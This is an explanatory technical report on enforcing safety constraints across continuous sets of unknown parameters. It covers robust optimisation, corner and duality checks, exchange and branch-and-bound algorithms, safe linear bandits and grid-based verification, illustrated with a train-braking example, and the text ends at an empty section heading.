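# Enforcing safety constraints over continuous parameter spaces in learning systems

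## What does it mean for an action to be safe under every model the data allow?

Enforcing safety constraints over a continuous parameter space means choosing actions that are safe for every value of an unknown quantity that the evidence allows, where those values form a continuum. The problem arises wherever a system has to act before it has finished learning, for example before it knows the mass of a robot's payload or the friction of a road. Control engineers have long studied it as robust control, and operations researchers study it as robust optimisation. It also arises in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, when designers want the system to stay safe while it explores. Some proposals for guarding general AI systems also rely on checking actions in this way.

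Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, trace every safety guarantee to the assumptions and structure that the designer writes into the problem, so the terms need careful definitions. A parameter, written θ, is an unknown number, or list of numbers, that determines how a system responds to an action. In a parameterised model, the designer knows the form of the equations but not the parameters in them. The consistent set, written Θ, contains every parameter value that the assumptions and the data so far do not rule out. An option, written a, is anything the system may choose: a control input, a controller setting or a plan of several steps. A constraint function g(a, θ) expresses the safety requirement as a number. When θ is the true value, option a is safe if g(a, θ) is at most 0 and unsafe if it is positive.

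### A train with uncertain brakes

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a shield with a train that must stop before a fixed point on the track. A shield is a runtime check that replaces any proposed action it cannot show to be safe. The train's controller commands an acceleration u, but the real acceleration is θu + φ, where θ scales the command and φ adds a constant push or drag.

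Suppose that θ lies in [0.8, 1.2] and φ in [−0.1, 0.1] m/s², that the strongest brake command is −1 m/s², and that the train is running at 20 m/s. The parameter is the pair (θ, φ), and the consistent set Θ is a rectangle. Full braking slows the train at a rate of θ − φ, and a train that slows at a constant rate b from speed v needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. The train needs 200 m at the best guess, θ = 1 and φ = 0. It needs 285.7 m at the worst corner of the rectangle, θ = 0.8 and φ = 0.1, where it slows at only 0.7 m/s².

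Suppose the train accelerates at u = 0.5 for one second and then brakes fully. Under the best guess, it covers 20.25 m in the first second, reaches 20.5 m/s and needs another 210.1 m to stop, for a total of 230.4 m. In the worst case, the first second is the same, because 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 is also 0.5, but braking takes 300.2 m and the total is 320.4 m. A measurement taken during that second could not distinguish the two cases. With 300 m of track left, a controller that uses only the best guess accepts this option with almost 70 m to spare, while one that requires safety for the whole rectangle rejects it because the train might overrun by 20 m.

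The rule behind the refusal is the robust constraint:

g(a, θ) ≤ 0 for all θ in Θ.

An equivalent form is

max g(a, θ) ≤ 0, with the maximum taken over all θ in Θ.

Every value of g is at most 0 exactly when its largest value is at most 0. (The maximum exists when Θ is closed and bounded and g is continuous. Otherwise, the least upper bound takes its place.) For the train, g is the total stopping distance minus 300 m, and its maximum over the rectangle is 20.4 m.

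If the best guess is correct, the refused option was safe. The performance lost through such refusals is called conservatism. With 300 m left, the robust constraint rules out even one second of coasting, because in the worst case the train would then stop 308.6 m from its current position. The constraint permits only commands of about −0.37 m/s² or below, so the train must already brake at more than a third of full strength.

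The guard that Feng and colleagues derive for their train is slightly stricter still. It uses the upper bound on θ for the one second of acceleration and the lower bound for the braking, and predicts 326.4 m. This keeps the formula simple and the guard safe, but makes the guard six metres stricter than necessary, because no train has θ = 1.2 and θ = 0.8 at once.

### One decision, infinitely many constraints

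The robust constraint requires one option that is safe for every θ, which is a much stronger demand than a safe option for each θ. For every braking strength there is a last moment at which the driver can start to brake in time, but a controller that does not know the braking strength cannot tell when that moment is. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog, 2015) includes this requirement among three assumptions of the basic theory. The decision maker fixes all decisions before the true data appear, tolerates no violation while the data lie inside the chosen set, and bears responsibility only for that case. If the true braking rate turns out to be 0.5 m/s², outside the set, the calculation for the train does not guarantee safety.

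We can relax the assumption about timing by letting some decisions wait for more information. Gorissen and colleagues describe these "wait and see" decisions, such as a factory's output for next month, which managers set after seeing this month's sales. The option is then a rule for reacting to new information, and the rule must still be safe for every θ.

The train problem has one decision variable, u, and one constraint for each point of the rectangle. Such a problem, with finitely many decision variables and infinitely many constraints, is called a semi-infinite program. The same form covers several requirements, because g can be the largest of several constraint functions. To handle an uncertain cost, the designer adds a variable t, requires the cost to be at most t for all θ, and minimises t.

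A problem with infinitely many constraints can still be easy to solve. At 20 m/s the train's stopping distance rises with φ and falls with θ whatever the command, so checking one corner of the rectangle is enough. This shortcut depends on how the train behaves and does not hold in general. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, report that the robust version of an arbitrary convex problem is in general intractable, even though convex problems are usually considered manageable. The obstacle is the inner maximisation over the parameter. According to *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization* (2026), this maximisation has an explicit solution in special cases, such as when the constraint depends linearly on the parameter and the set is a box or an ellipsoid, but in most cases it has none.

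### Where the worst-case rule comes from

The rule goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. In the decision problems of *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950), the experimenter knows only that the true probability distribution belongs to a given class. Each decision procedure has a risk, meaning an expected loss plus the cost of experimenting, which depends on which distribution in the class is the true one. An experimenter who has a prior distribution over the class can minimise the average risk. Wald thought it generally reasonable to minimise the largest risk when a prior does not exist or the experimenter does not know it. Under weak conditions, this worst-case solution also minimises the average risk under one particular prior, called the least favourable prior.

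Wald also saw that some errors should not be measured on the same scale as others, since one may cause deaths and another only financial loss. The theory therefore lets the experimenter set a fixed bound on some risks, which is close to a safety constraint, before minimising the rest.

Sniedovich, in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, shows how to fold constraints into the worst-case rule by assigning a payoff of minus infinity to any option that violates a requirement in any possible state. One example has three options and four states. The first option has payoffs of 9, 9, 8 and 9 but is excluded because it violates the constraints in two of the states. The second has payoffs of 3, 9, 6 and 8, the third has payoffs of 4, 4, 5 and 6, and both satisfy the constraints in every state. Under Wald's rule the third is best, because its worst payoff is 4 and the second's is 3. But the robust constraint determines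 only which options are admissible, so a designer can require safety in every state and still rank the admissible options by average payoff. If the four states are equally likely, the second option then ranks first, with an average of 6.5 against 4.75.

The idea entered mathematical programming with Soyster (1973), *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming*, which defines the feasible region by requiring one set to contain another instead of by listing fixed inequalities. It became a separate field only in the late 1990s. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998), in *Robust Convex Optimization*, stated the problem in what is now its standard form, where the data may lie anywhere in an uncertainty set and the constraints must hold for every value in that set. Bertsimas and colleagues attribute the surge of interest to this work together with the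 fast algorithms for convex problems that were available by then.

### Four guarantees that share the word "safe"

Engineers and researchers call an option safe in at least four senses. The table applies each one to accelerating the train for one second with 300 m left. The belief in the second row is a uniform distribution over the rectangle.

| Guarantee | Test for option a | Stopping distance and verdict |
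|---|---|---|
| Safe at the best estimate θ̂ | g(a, θ̂) ≤ 0 | 230.4 m: accept |
| Safe on average over a belief | average of g(a, θ) ≤ 0 | about 234 m: accept |
| Safe for all θ in Θ | max of g(a, θ) over Θ ≤ 0 | 320.4 m: refuse |
| Safe for all θ in a set that contains the truth with probability 1−δ | max of g(a, θ) over that set ≤ 0 | depends on the set; refuse if it is the same rectangle |

Testing an action only at the best parameter estimate takes little computation, but it doesn't show whether the action is safe at nearby values. Brunke and colleagues describe adaptive control, a family of methods that keep tuning a controller to the current estimate. These methods tend to overfit the latest observations, and in general the estimate is not guaranteed to converge to the true value. Robust control instead fixes one controller in advance that works for all disturbances within a known bound.

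Under the uniform belief, the mean stopping distance is well short of the 300 m mark, but the train still has about a 1.6% probability of overrunning it. A designer can bound this probability instead of the mean. Brunke and colleagues call this a probabilistic constraint and rank it between hard constraints, which must always hold, and soft ones, which include limits on an expected total cost. The train could accelerate if the required probability of stopping in time were 95%, but not if it were 99%. Both results depend on the belief, and the uniform distribution was an arbitrary choice.

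A portfolio experiment by Bertsimas and colleagues shows how much a wrong belief about returns can raise the risk of a loss. They divided wealth among ten risky assets using 300 monthly returns, first by solving the exact probabilistic problem and then by requiring an adequate return for every case in an uncertainty set. When the assumed distribution was right, the exact method lowered the probability of a loss by at most 2–3%. When they randomly perturbed each return by up to 1%, the loss probability of the exact solutions rose by as much as 5–6%. With perturbations of up to 2%, at least one of the robust methods always did better. This was a single random trial, though they describe such results as typical. Solving 600 robust problems took just under ten minutes, while solving eight probabilistic ones took about 5.2 hours.

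Guaranteeing safety for every θ in Θ requires no belief about which values are likely, but Θ must contain the true value, which is hard to ensure. If the train's sensors have Gaussian noise, errors can be any size, so no measurement strictly rules out any value of θ, and a system that deletes only impossible values will never delete one. To narrow Θ, the designer must either assume a hard limit on the noise or accept a small probability that the guarantee is wrong.

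Much of the work on safe learning takes the second course. Feng and colleagues compute bounds on θ and φ from noisy measurements, each with a stated probability of being wrong, and subtract these probabilities from a safety budget, typically as small as one in a million for the whole run. In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026), the unknown is a function, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle under a given controller setting. The method needs upper and lower bounds that enclose this function at all settings with a probability that the user chooses. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) describes a related algorithm that intersects each new confidence interval with the earlier ones, so the set of settings it classifies as safe can only grow. Both papers use "parameter" for the controller setting,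 which this report calls an option.

The meaning of "with probability 1−δ" depends on whether the system builds its set once or repeatedly. If it builds one set and keeps it, δ covers the entire run, because the set either contains the true model or does not. If it builds a new set at every step and each may fail with probability 0.001, the failure probabilities add up to 1 after 1,000 steps and the bound guarantees nothing, which is why Feng and colleagues need a budget.

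Some problems also don't require the set to contain the true parameters. Bertsimas and colleagues give a bound for a linear constraint whose coefficients have independent errors, symmetric around zero and limited in size. If the constraint holds throughout an ellipsoid of radius Ω, measured in units of the largest possible error, it fails with a probability of at most e^(−Ω²/2), or about 1.1% for Ω = 3, regardless of the number of coefficients. If 100 coefficients are each off by the full amount in one direction or the other, the true values always lie at radius 10, far outside the ellipsoid, but the bound still holds because the errors mostly cancel. A train with one faulty brake doesn't have many independent errors that can cancel, so its set has to contain the true value.

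### Two continuous sets

So far the option was fixed and only the parameters varied. A controller also has to find the option, usually from a range that is continuous too. The train's command can be any number between full braking and full power, and the parameters can be any point in the rectangle.

*A global approach for generalized semi-infinte programs with polyhedral parameter sets* (2025) contains a small control problem of this kind. A point starts at (−2, 0) and should get as close as possible to (1.5, −0.5) in one step, while staying outside a disc of radius √2 around the origin and on the permitted side of a line. The control has two components, each between −1 and 1. A disturbance shifts the result by up to 0.1 along one axis and 0.2 along the other, and the constraints must hold for every possible shift.

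Designers can remove one of the two infinities by limiting the controller to a finite list of settings. The 2026 work on function-based uncertainty assumes such a list, which may come from discretising a continuous range. Each command on a list of 1,000 train commands must still be safe at every point of the rectangle. For the train, all the commands have the same worst corner, so the controller can check them with one formula. In other systems the worst parameter changes with the option, so a search through the options must also search through the parameters for each option it tries.

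## When can infinitely many parameter values be checked exactly?

For a fixed option a, checking the robust constraint requires only the largest value of g(a, θ) over the consistent set. If g and Θ have suitable shapes, a system can compute this value exactly. Otherwise, it can often compute an upper bound, which is safe to use but may lead it to reject some safe options. With a lower bound, an option can pass the check and still be unsafe for some θ.

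### Checking the corners

A polytope is a bounded region with flat faces, such as the train's rectangle or a box in more dimensions. If Θ is a polytope and g is convex in θ, then g reaches its largest value at a corner. Convexity means that the value of g at a weighted average of points is never more than the same weighted average of its values at those points. Every θ in a polytope is a weighted average of the corners v₁, …, vₖ, with weights λ₁, …, λₖ that are at least 0 and add up to 1. Therefore

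g(a, θ) ≤ λ₁g(a, v₁) + … + λₖg(a, vₖ) ≤ the largest of g(a, v₁), …, g(a, vₖ).

The train meets this condition. Its braking distance is v²/(2b), where the speed v and the braking rate b are both linear in θ and φ. The square of a linear function divided by a positive linear function is convex. If the train accelerates at u = 0.5 for one second and then brakes, the stopping distances at the four corners are 181.9, 215.1, 249.1 and 320.4 m. No other point of the rectangle can give more than 320.4 m.

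Without convexity, checking only the corners can lead us to approve an unsafe option. If g = 0.5 − θ² and θ lies in [−1, 1], both ends give −0.5, but θ = 0 gives 0.5. But for a box, g only has to be convex in each parameter with the others held fixed. From any point, we can then move one parameter at a time to an end of its range without lowering g, until we reach a corner. For example, the product θ₁θ₂ meets this weaker condition even though it is not convex.

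A box with p parameters has 2ᵖ corners, so the number of checks grows quickly. *A nonlinear model predictive control framework using reference generic terminal ingredients* (Köhler, Müller and Allgöwer, 2019) uses corner checks to design part of a model predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. The safety condition must hold at every operating point, and p parameters describe how the system's behaviour changes from one point to another. A fixed target requires checking 2ᵖ corners. If the target moves, the parameters at the next step matter too, and the count rises to 6ᵖ, or 4ᵖ for a slightly larger set with a simpler shape. For p = 10, these counts are 1,024, about 60 million and about 1 million. The method also needs an extra constraint to ensure the curvature that corner checks rely on, which makes the design more conservative.

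Checking one corner is enough if g is monotone, meaning that it only rises or only falls as each parameter increases. We set each parameter to its harmful end and evaluate g once. This works for the train at 20 m/s, even though a larger θ both strengthens the brakes and makes the train gain more speed in the first second. Differentiating the stopping distance shows that for u = 0.5 the stronger braking outweighs the extra speed whenever braking lasts more than about 1.4 seconds, and here it lasts at least 15.

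The order reverses for a train that starts from rest. With φ = 0.1, it travels 0.43 m before stopping if θ = 0.8 and 0.57 m if θ = 1.2. A guard that always used the high-speed corner would underestimate the distance, so a designer has to establish monotonicity for every state and option where the shortcut applies.

### Linear constraints and ellipsoids

Systems that estimate θ by least squares usually end up with an ellipsoid rather than a box. Its centre is the estimate θ̂, a matrix V records how much data the system has in each direction, and a number β sets the overall size:

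Θ = {θ : (θ − θ̂)ᵀV(θ − θ̂) ≤ β²}.

If the safety requirement is a·θ ≤ c, the option is safe for every θ in this set exactly when

a·θ̂ + β√(aᵀV⁻¹a) ≤ c.

To see why, write θ = θ̂ + βV^(−1/2)w, where w is any vector of length at most 1. Then a·θ equals a·θ̂ plus β times the inner product of V^(−1/2)a and w. This inner product is largest when w is the unit vector in the direction of V^(−1/2)a, and it then equals the length of V^(−1/2)a, which is √(aᵀV⁻¹a).

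Suppose that θ̂ = (1, 0.5), V is diagonal with entries 100 and 4, β = 2 and c = 1.3. Option (1, 0) scores 1 + 2/√100 = 1.2 and passes. Option (0, 1) has half the estimated cost, but it scores 0.5 + 2/√4 = 1.5 and fails because the system has little data about the second parameter. The system can still learn about that parameter safely by trying the scaled-down option (0, 0.867), which scores exactly 1.3 before rounding. Each trial of an option x adds xxᵀ to V, so if θ̂ and β stayed the same, three such trials would let (0, 1) pass.

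Researchers have studied this rule closely in linear bandits. In a bandit problem, a learner chooses one option in each of T rounds and observes only a noisy result of that choice. Its regret is the total performance it loses compared with always choosing the best safe option. If regret grows like √T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, allow only options that are safe for every parameter in the ellipsoid. At first, the learner knows only a bound on the length of the parameter vector, so it picks random options from the small set that this bound guarantees to be safe. It then switches to the ellipsoid rule and picks the allowed option with the lowest optimistic estimate of loss. With probability 1 − δ, the ellipsoids contain the true parameter in all rounds at once, so the failure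 probabilities don't add up from round to round. In exchange, β grows slowly with the number of rounds.

The learner may lose performance because the best option fails the check, a loss that Amani and colleagues call the "regret of safety". If the best option satisfies the constraint with a known positive margin, a short exploration phase is enough for it to pass the check, and regret over T rounds is of order √T up to logarithmic factors. If the margin is zero or unknown, their bound is of order T^(2/3). For a million rounds, these rates are 1,000 and 10,000 before constants and logarithms. With a linear loss and a convex set of options, however, the margin is positive only when the safety constraint does not change which option is best.

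Later methods need no margin, but they also give the learner a noisy measurement of the constraint. Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits*, choose a direction optimistically and then shrink the option until it passes the ellipsoid check, as in the example above. Their regret is of order d√T up to logarithms, where d is the number of parameters, and inversely proportional to the limit on the constraint. An earlier method based on random sampling had a bound of order d^(3/2)√T. In a related problem, the expected reward must stay above a floor. Khezeli and Bitar (2019), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, start from one option known to be safe and prove an expected regret of order √T log T. Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, obtain the same rate with one algorithm and √T log^(3/2) T with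 another.

Checking one option takes a single formula, but finding the best one can be much harder. *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) reports that most earlier methods that enforce safety strictly are NP-hard in their exact form, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Practical versions relax the objective but keep the square-root term in every constraint. The paper's method instead adds random noise to the estimates, solves a problem with linear constraints, and moves the solution towards a known safe option until it is safe. Its regret is of order √(d³T) up to logarithmic factors, the same as for the practical versions, and with high probability no option it chooses violates a constraint.

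The ellipsoid rule limits only the expected cost, so the actual cost can still exceed the limit. If the cost in the worked example fluctuates with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, a standard tail bound adds 0.30 to the score to give 99% confidence in each round, and option (1, 0) fails at 1.5. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) adds such a term for problems like choosing a drug dose, where larger doses have less predictable effects. Its method uses a formula to find the worst parameter in the ellipsoid and keeps regret at order d√T up to logarithms. In the paper's experiments, the cost exceeded its limit in 0.02% of rounds, compared with 13–24% for a method that controlled only the expected cost.

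*Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (2024) includes a weaker requirement, in which the learner picks an option at random and only the expected cost averaged over that choice must stay within the limit. A coin toss between options with expected costs of 0.6 and 2.0 would meet a limit of 1.3.

### Replacing "for all" with "there exists"

When a planner searches over options, each option has its own worst θ, so the search contains a maximisation over θ. Duality removes this inner maximisation. Suppose two unknown unit costs, θ₁ and θ₂, are nonnegative and satisfy θ₁ ≤ 1.2, θ₂ ≤ 1.5 and θ₁ + θ₂ ≤ 2. An option uses two units of the first resource and one of the second, and its cost must not exceed 3.5. Adding the first and third inequalities gives 2θ₁ + θ₂ ≤ 3.2, which proves that the option stays within the limit for every θ in the set. The proof consists of the weights 1, 0 and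 1, which multiply the three inequalities before they are added.

Any valid set of weights gives an upper bound on the worst case. For linear problems, the best weights give the worst case exactly (strong duality). In the example, the costs (1.2, 0.8) reach 3.2. A planner can therefore replace the requirement "for all θ" with "there exist weights that prove the bound" and choose the option and the weights together. Gorissen and colleagues note that the planner doesn't have to find the best weights, because any valid weights that bring the bound under the limit are enough.

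Duality scales far better than checking corners because it needs only one weight per face, and a box with 20 parameters has 40 faces but about a million corners. The table gives the results for a linear constraint a·θ ≤ c, where rᵢ is the largest possible error in the ith parameter.

| Shape of Θ | Exact robust constraint | Problem when a is also chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Box | a·θ̂ + sum of all rᵢ\|aᵢ\| ≤ c | linear program |
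| Box in which at most Γ parameters deviate | a·θ̂ + sum of the Γ largest rᵢ\|aᵢ\| ≤ c | linear program |
| General polytope | some set of weights proves the bound | linear program |
| Ellipsoid | a·θ̂ + β√(aᵀV⁻¹a) ≤ c | second-order cone program |

Duality can save much of the work of checking the box with limited deviations, which Bertsimas and colleagues attribute to Bertsimas and Sim. With 100 parameters and Γ = 10, there are about 17 trillion ways to choose which 10 deviate. Checking a fixed option only requires sorting 100 numbers, and when the option is also unknown, duality produces a linear program of moderate size.

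Duality also works for some nonlinear constraints. *Algorithm Engineering in Robust Optimization* (2015) describes a general version for constraints that are concave in θ over a convex set, subject to technical conditions. The corner check instead requires constraints that are convex in θ, and linear constraints meet both requirements. The duality derivations follow a fixed pattern, and *Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) aims to automate them with language models.

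### Exchange algorithms

If no such reformulation is available, a planner can build up a finite list of bad cases. Blankenship and Falk described this method for general semi-infinite programs in 1976, and Gorissen and colleagues recommend a version they call the "adversarial approach". The planner starts with a short list of parameter values, often only the best guess, and finds the best option that is safe for all of them. It then searches Θ for the value that violates the constraint most under this option, adds it to the list and solves again. It stops when the search finds no violation.

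Suppose the train has 300 m of track left and the planner must choose the largest safe command, up to u = 1, for the next second. Under the best-guess parameters, u = 1 gives a stopping distance of 241 m, which is acceptable. The worst parameters for this command, θ = 0.8 and φ = 0.1, give 332.5 m, which is more than the track left, so the planner adds them to its list. The best command then falls to about −0.37. The same parameters are still the worst for this new command, so the constraint holds for all parameter values and the algorithm stops after two rounds.

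Gorissen and colleagues report that the method often needs only a few rounds and can be faster than duality even for polytopes. It also keeps the structure of the original problem, because each round only adds constraints of the same type. But the options it produces before it finishes are generally unsafe, so a planner that runs out of time may have no usable option.

The guarantee depends on finding the worst θ, which a local search may fail to do. A local search moves uphill from a starting point until no small step increases g. Suppose that g = θ² − 2 and θ lies in [−1, 1.5]. A local search that starts at θ = −0.2 climbs to θ = −1, where g is −1. Because it finds no violation, the exchange algorithm stops and accepts the option, although g is 0.25 at θ = 1.5. A local search can therefore prove that an option is unsafe, but proving that it is safe generally requires a global search. If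 g is concave in θ and Θ is convex, a local search is enough because every local maximum is also global.

Köhler and colleagues point out the same danger in calculating how large a region around the target their backup controller can handle. Standard solvers are faster than testing many sample points, but they can stop at a local optimum and return a region too large for the guarantee to hold.

### Bounding the worst case with intervals

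Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound without any search. It replaces each uncertain number with an interval and applies simple rules, so the sum of [1, 2] and [3, 5] is [4, 7]. The result contains every possible value, but it can be too wide when the same parameter appears more than once. If x lies in [−1, 2], multiplying the interval by itself gives [−2, 4], although x² can't be negative. *Rigorous constraint satisfaction for sampled linear systems* (Schulze Darup, 2016) uses a separate rule for powers, which gives the correct [0, 4].

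The train's guard likewise treats one θ as two separate parameters, so it gives 326.4 m instead of 320.4 m. If the system splits the range of θ in half and bounds each half separately, the larger bound is 323.4 m. With four pieces, the largest bound is 321.9 m, so the error halves each time.

Branch-and-bound algorithms make these divisions only where needed. Schulze Darup's version checks whether a linear system violates its limits between two measurements, so the continuous quantity is time. On each piece, the algorithm uses intervals to bound the first and second derivatives. If the function is monotone or convex there, checking the endpoints gives the exact maximum, and if it is concave, a local search finds it. Otherwise, the algorithm computes an upper bound. It discards pieces that can't contain the overall maximum and divides the most uncertain one that remains. Schulze Darup proves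 that it finishes in finite time with an upper bound as close to the true maximum as the user wants. Having many parameters requires much more computation, since dividing each of ten ranges into four pieces already produces about a million boxes.

In the same way, a system can use any simpler set that contains Θ. In the worked example, option (1, 1) has a worst-case cost of 2.52 over the ellipsoid and 2.70 over the smallest box around it. Sometimes the larger set gives the same answer. Gorissen and colleagues show that if g is linear in θ, filling in the gaps and dents of Θ to make it convex does not change the answer. Treating one θ as two is also harmless when the two copies belong to separate requirements, because each requirement must hold for every θ anyway.

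In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues apply enclosing sets to neural network controllers. They pass a whole set of possible inputs through the network at once and penalise large output sets during training. Verification then succeeded for input disturbances up to nine times larger than with standard reinforcement learning. The uncertainty is in the network's observations, not in the parameters of the system it controls.

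### Where exact checking becomes too hard

Some robust constraints have no efficient exact check unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider unlikely. The corner theorem reduces infinitely many values to a finite number, but that number may still be enormous. For example, suppose each parameter belongs to a node in a network and lies between −1 and 1, and g adds up (θᵢ − θⱼ)²/4 over all links. This function is convex, so its maximum is at a corner, where every parameter is −1 or 1. Each corner divides the nodes into two groups, and g counts the links between them. Maximizing g is therefore the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard.

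A small change in the shape of Θ can make an exact check intractable. Bertsimas and colleagues report that a convex quadratic constraint has an exact and efficient reformulation when Θ is a single ellipsoid, even though the inner maximisation is not convex. If Θ is a polytope or the intersection of several ellipsoids, the problem is NP-hard. For semidefinite constraints, which require a matrix to have no negative eigenvalues and are common in control, the problem is generally intractable even when Θ is a single ellipsoid.

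A robust problem can be hard even with only two possible parameter values. For example, finding the route through a network that minimises the longer of its travel times under two scenarios is NP-hard. If each link's travel time instead lies anywhere in an interval and at most Γ of the n links can be slow, there are infinitely many possible values, but a planner can find the robust route by solving at most n + 1 ordinary shortest-path problems.

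The same contrast appears in Markov decision processes (MDPs), models with states, actions and probabilities of moving between states. If the unknown probabilities can vary independently from state to state, an algorithm can find the worst case one state at a time, working backwards from the end. If one parameter affects many states, its worst value for one state may be harmless in another. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that with general coupling of this kind, even evaluating the worst case of a fixed plan is NP-hard.

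A system can ignore the coupling and let each state have its own worst case, which gives a safe but sometimes very loose bound. Suppose a delivery robot must cross a bridge and return, and a steady wind changes its chance of success to 0.8 + θ on the way out and 0.8 − θ on the way back, with θ between −0.1 and 0.1. Its chance of completing both crossings is 0.64 − θ², which is at least 0.63. Assuming that the wind is against the robot in both directions lowers the bound to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so a shield that requires a 0.6 chance of success blocks the trip.

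## What is lost when finitely many parameter values stand in for all of them?

When no exact method fits, a system can check an option at finitely many parameter values, chosen on a regular grid or at random, and let them represent the rest. A grid can still prove safety for every θ if the designer knows how fast g can change, but the number of points grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Random sampling takes much less computation but gives a weaker guarantee.

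### The gaps in a grid

Suppose again that the train accelerates at u = 0.5 for one second and then brakes fully. The stopping distance rises with φ, so we can fix φ at 0.1 and vary only θ, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. A designer divides this range into four equal cells and checks the midpoint of each. The train needs 301.1, 269.3, 244.2 and 223.9 m at θ = 0.85, 0.95, 1.05 and 1.15 respectively. All four distances are below 310 m, so that much track looks sufficient, but at θ = 0.8 the train needs 320.4 m and would overrun by more than ten metres.

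Adding the two ends of the range to the grid would fix this example, because the train's worst case lies at a corner, but not the general case.

Control engineers often use grids without allowing for the gaps between points. Köhler and colleagues call this "a common heuristic" and offer it as an alternative to their corner checks. If a condition is continuous and holds on a fine enough grid, it typically holds between the points too. For a chemical reactor with three state variables and one input, they check only the two extreme inputs, because the input enters the conditions linearly, and cover two of the state variables with 10² grid points. To size the region the backup controller can handle, they draw random deviations at each grid point and shrink the region until every deviation passes. Unlike the corner checks, gridding adds no conservatism, but they concede that it is computationally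 challenging for systems with many dimensions. They suggest gridding some dimensions and using corners for the others.

### A margin for the gaps

A Lipschitz constant L turns the heuristic into a proof, because it guarantees that g differs by at most Lr between two parameter values a distance r apart. The train's stopping distance changes fastest at θ = 0.8, at about 414 m per unit of θ. Every θ in the range lies within 0.05 of a grid point, so the true worst stopping distance exceeds the worst one on the grid by at most 414 × 0.05 = 20.7 m. Adding this margin to the worst distance on the grid gives a safe bound of 321.8 m, which is only 1.4 m stricter than necessary.

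The general rule is

max of g over Θ ≤ max of g over the grid + Lρ,

where ρ is the covering radius, the greatest distance from any point of Θ to its nearest grid point. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, give a version of this rule for choosing an option as well as checking one. The designer first finds the best option using only the grid points and then tests whether its worst value plus Lρ is at most 0. If the test fails, the designer needs a finer grid or an option with more slack.

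The proof holds only if L bounds the slope of g over the whole set. A designer who estimated the slope from the two worst grid values would get (301.1 − 269.3)/0.1 = 318, and the resulting bound of 317.0 m would be more than three metres too short. A designer with an explicit formula for g can bound its derivative over the whole set, but one who can only query a simulator usually has to assume a value for L.

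The number of checks grows exponentially with the number of parameters. A grid with k points per axis has kᵖ points for p parameters, so ten points per axis make 100 points for two parameters and 10¹⁰ for ten. At 1,000 checks per second, the larger grid takes about 116 days for a single option. Halving the margin in ten dimensions requires 1,024 times as many points.

### Refining only where the answer is undecided

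Most cells of a grid don't need to be small, so a system can split only the undecided ones, as branch-and-bound algorithms do. Suppose 321 m of track remain. With the 20.7 m margin, the three cells above θ = 0.9 have bounds of 290.0, 264.9 and 244.6 m, so they are safe. Only the cell from 0.8 to 0.9 is undecided, with a bound of 321.8 m. Dividing this cell in half also halves the margin, and the new midpoints at 0.825 and 0.875 give bounds of 320.8 and 302.7 m. Both are below 321 m, so the option is safe, and the proof took six evaluations instead of the eight that a uniformly finer grid would need. The reduction is much larger when there are several parameters and only a small part of the set is close to the limit.

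If only 320 m remained, repeated splitting would eventually reach a midpoint where the train overruns, which proves that the option is unsafe. If the track is exactly as long as the worst stopping distance, every midpoint passes, but the bound for the cell next to θ = 0.8 is always slightly above the limit, so the algorithm never finishes.

*Compatibility checking of multiple control barrier functions for input constrained systems* (Tan and Dimarogonas, 2022) applies this kind of subdivision to a grid of states. A control barrier function converts a limit on the state into a condition on the control input. When a system has several limits, the designer must know whether every state has a permitted input that meets all the conditions at once. The algorithm computes the available slack in these conditions at the centre of each cell, then uses Lipschitz constants to work out how far from the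 centre such an input is guaranteed to exist. It discards cells that lie entirely within that distance, subdivides the uncovered part of the others, and stops if it finds a centre where no input works.

In Tan and Dimarogonas's two-dimensional example, the algorithm settled none of the 200 cells in the first grid. The second grid had 4,869 smaller cells, of which 3,204 passed, and the algorithm settled the rest using a third grid. The check took 169 seconds on a laptop. With tighter limits on the input, the algorithm took 23 seconds to find a state with no permitted input. Tan and Dimarogonas prove that the algorithm finishes whenever the conditions hold everywhere with some margin. If the designer also sets a minimum cell size, it can return a third answer, that the margin is below a stated level. The two expect the number of cells to grow exponentially and regard the method as limited to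 low-dimensional systems.

An early learning system used a uniform grid in the same way. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to balance a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to recover from large angles. Their initial model had the wrong mass and no friction. The method relies on a Lyapunov function, a measure similar to energy that is zero at the upright position. If this measure falls at every step from every state in a region around the upright position, the pendulum stays in the region and returns to upright.

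The network passed the test only if, at every grid point in the region, a statistical model's upper confidence bound on the measure after the next step was below the current value by at least L times the covering radius. The confidence bound accounted for the unknown dynamics, and the Lipschitz margin for the states between grid points. As the system collected data inside the verified region, the bounds tightened and the region grew, and the pendulum never fell.

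In the experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues replaced the confidence width required by their theorem with a smaller fixed one, which gave a high probability of safety at each state separately but not across all states together. They also concede that the grid is subject to the curse of dimensionality, the exponential growth described above, and suggest adaptive grids for larger systems. Verification speed matters less here than in a runtime shield, because the system can safely keep using a verified network while it checks the next one.

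### Random samples and the scenario approach

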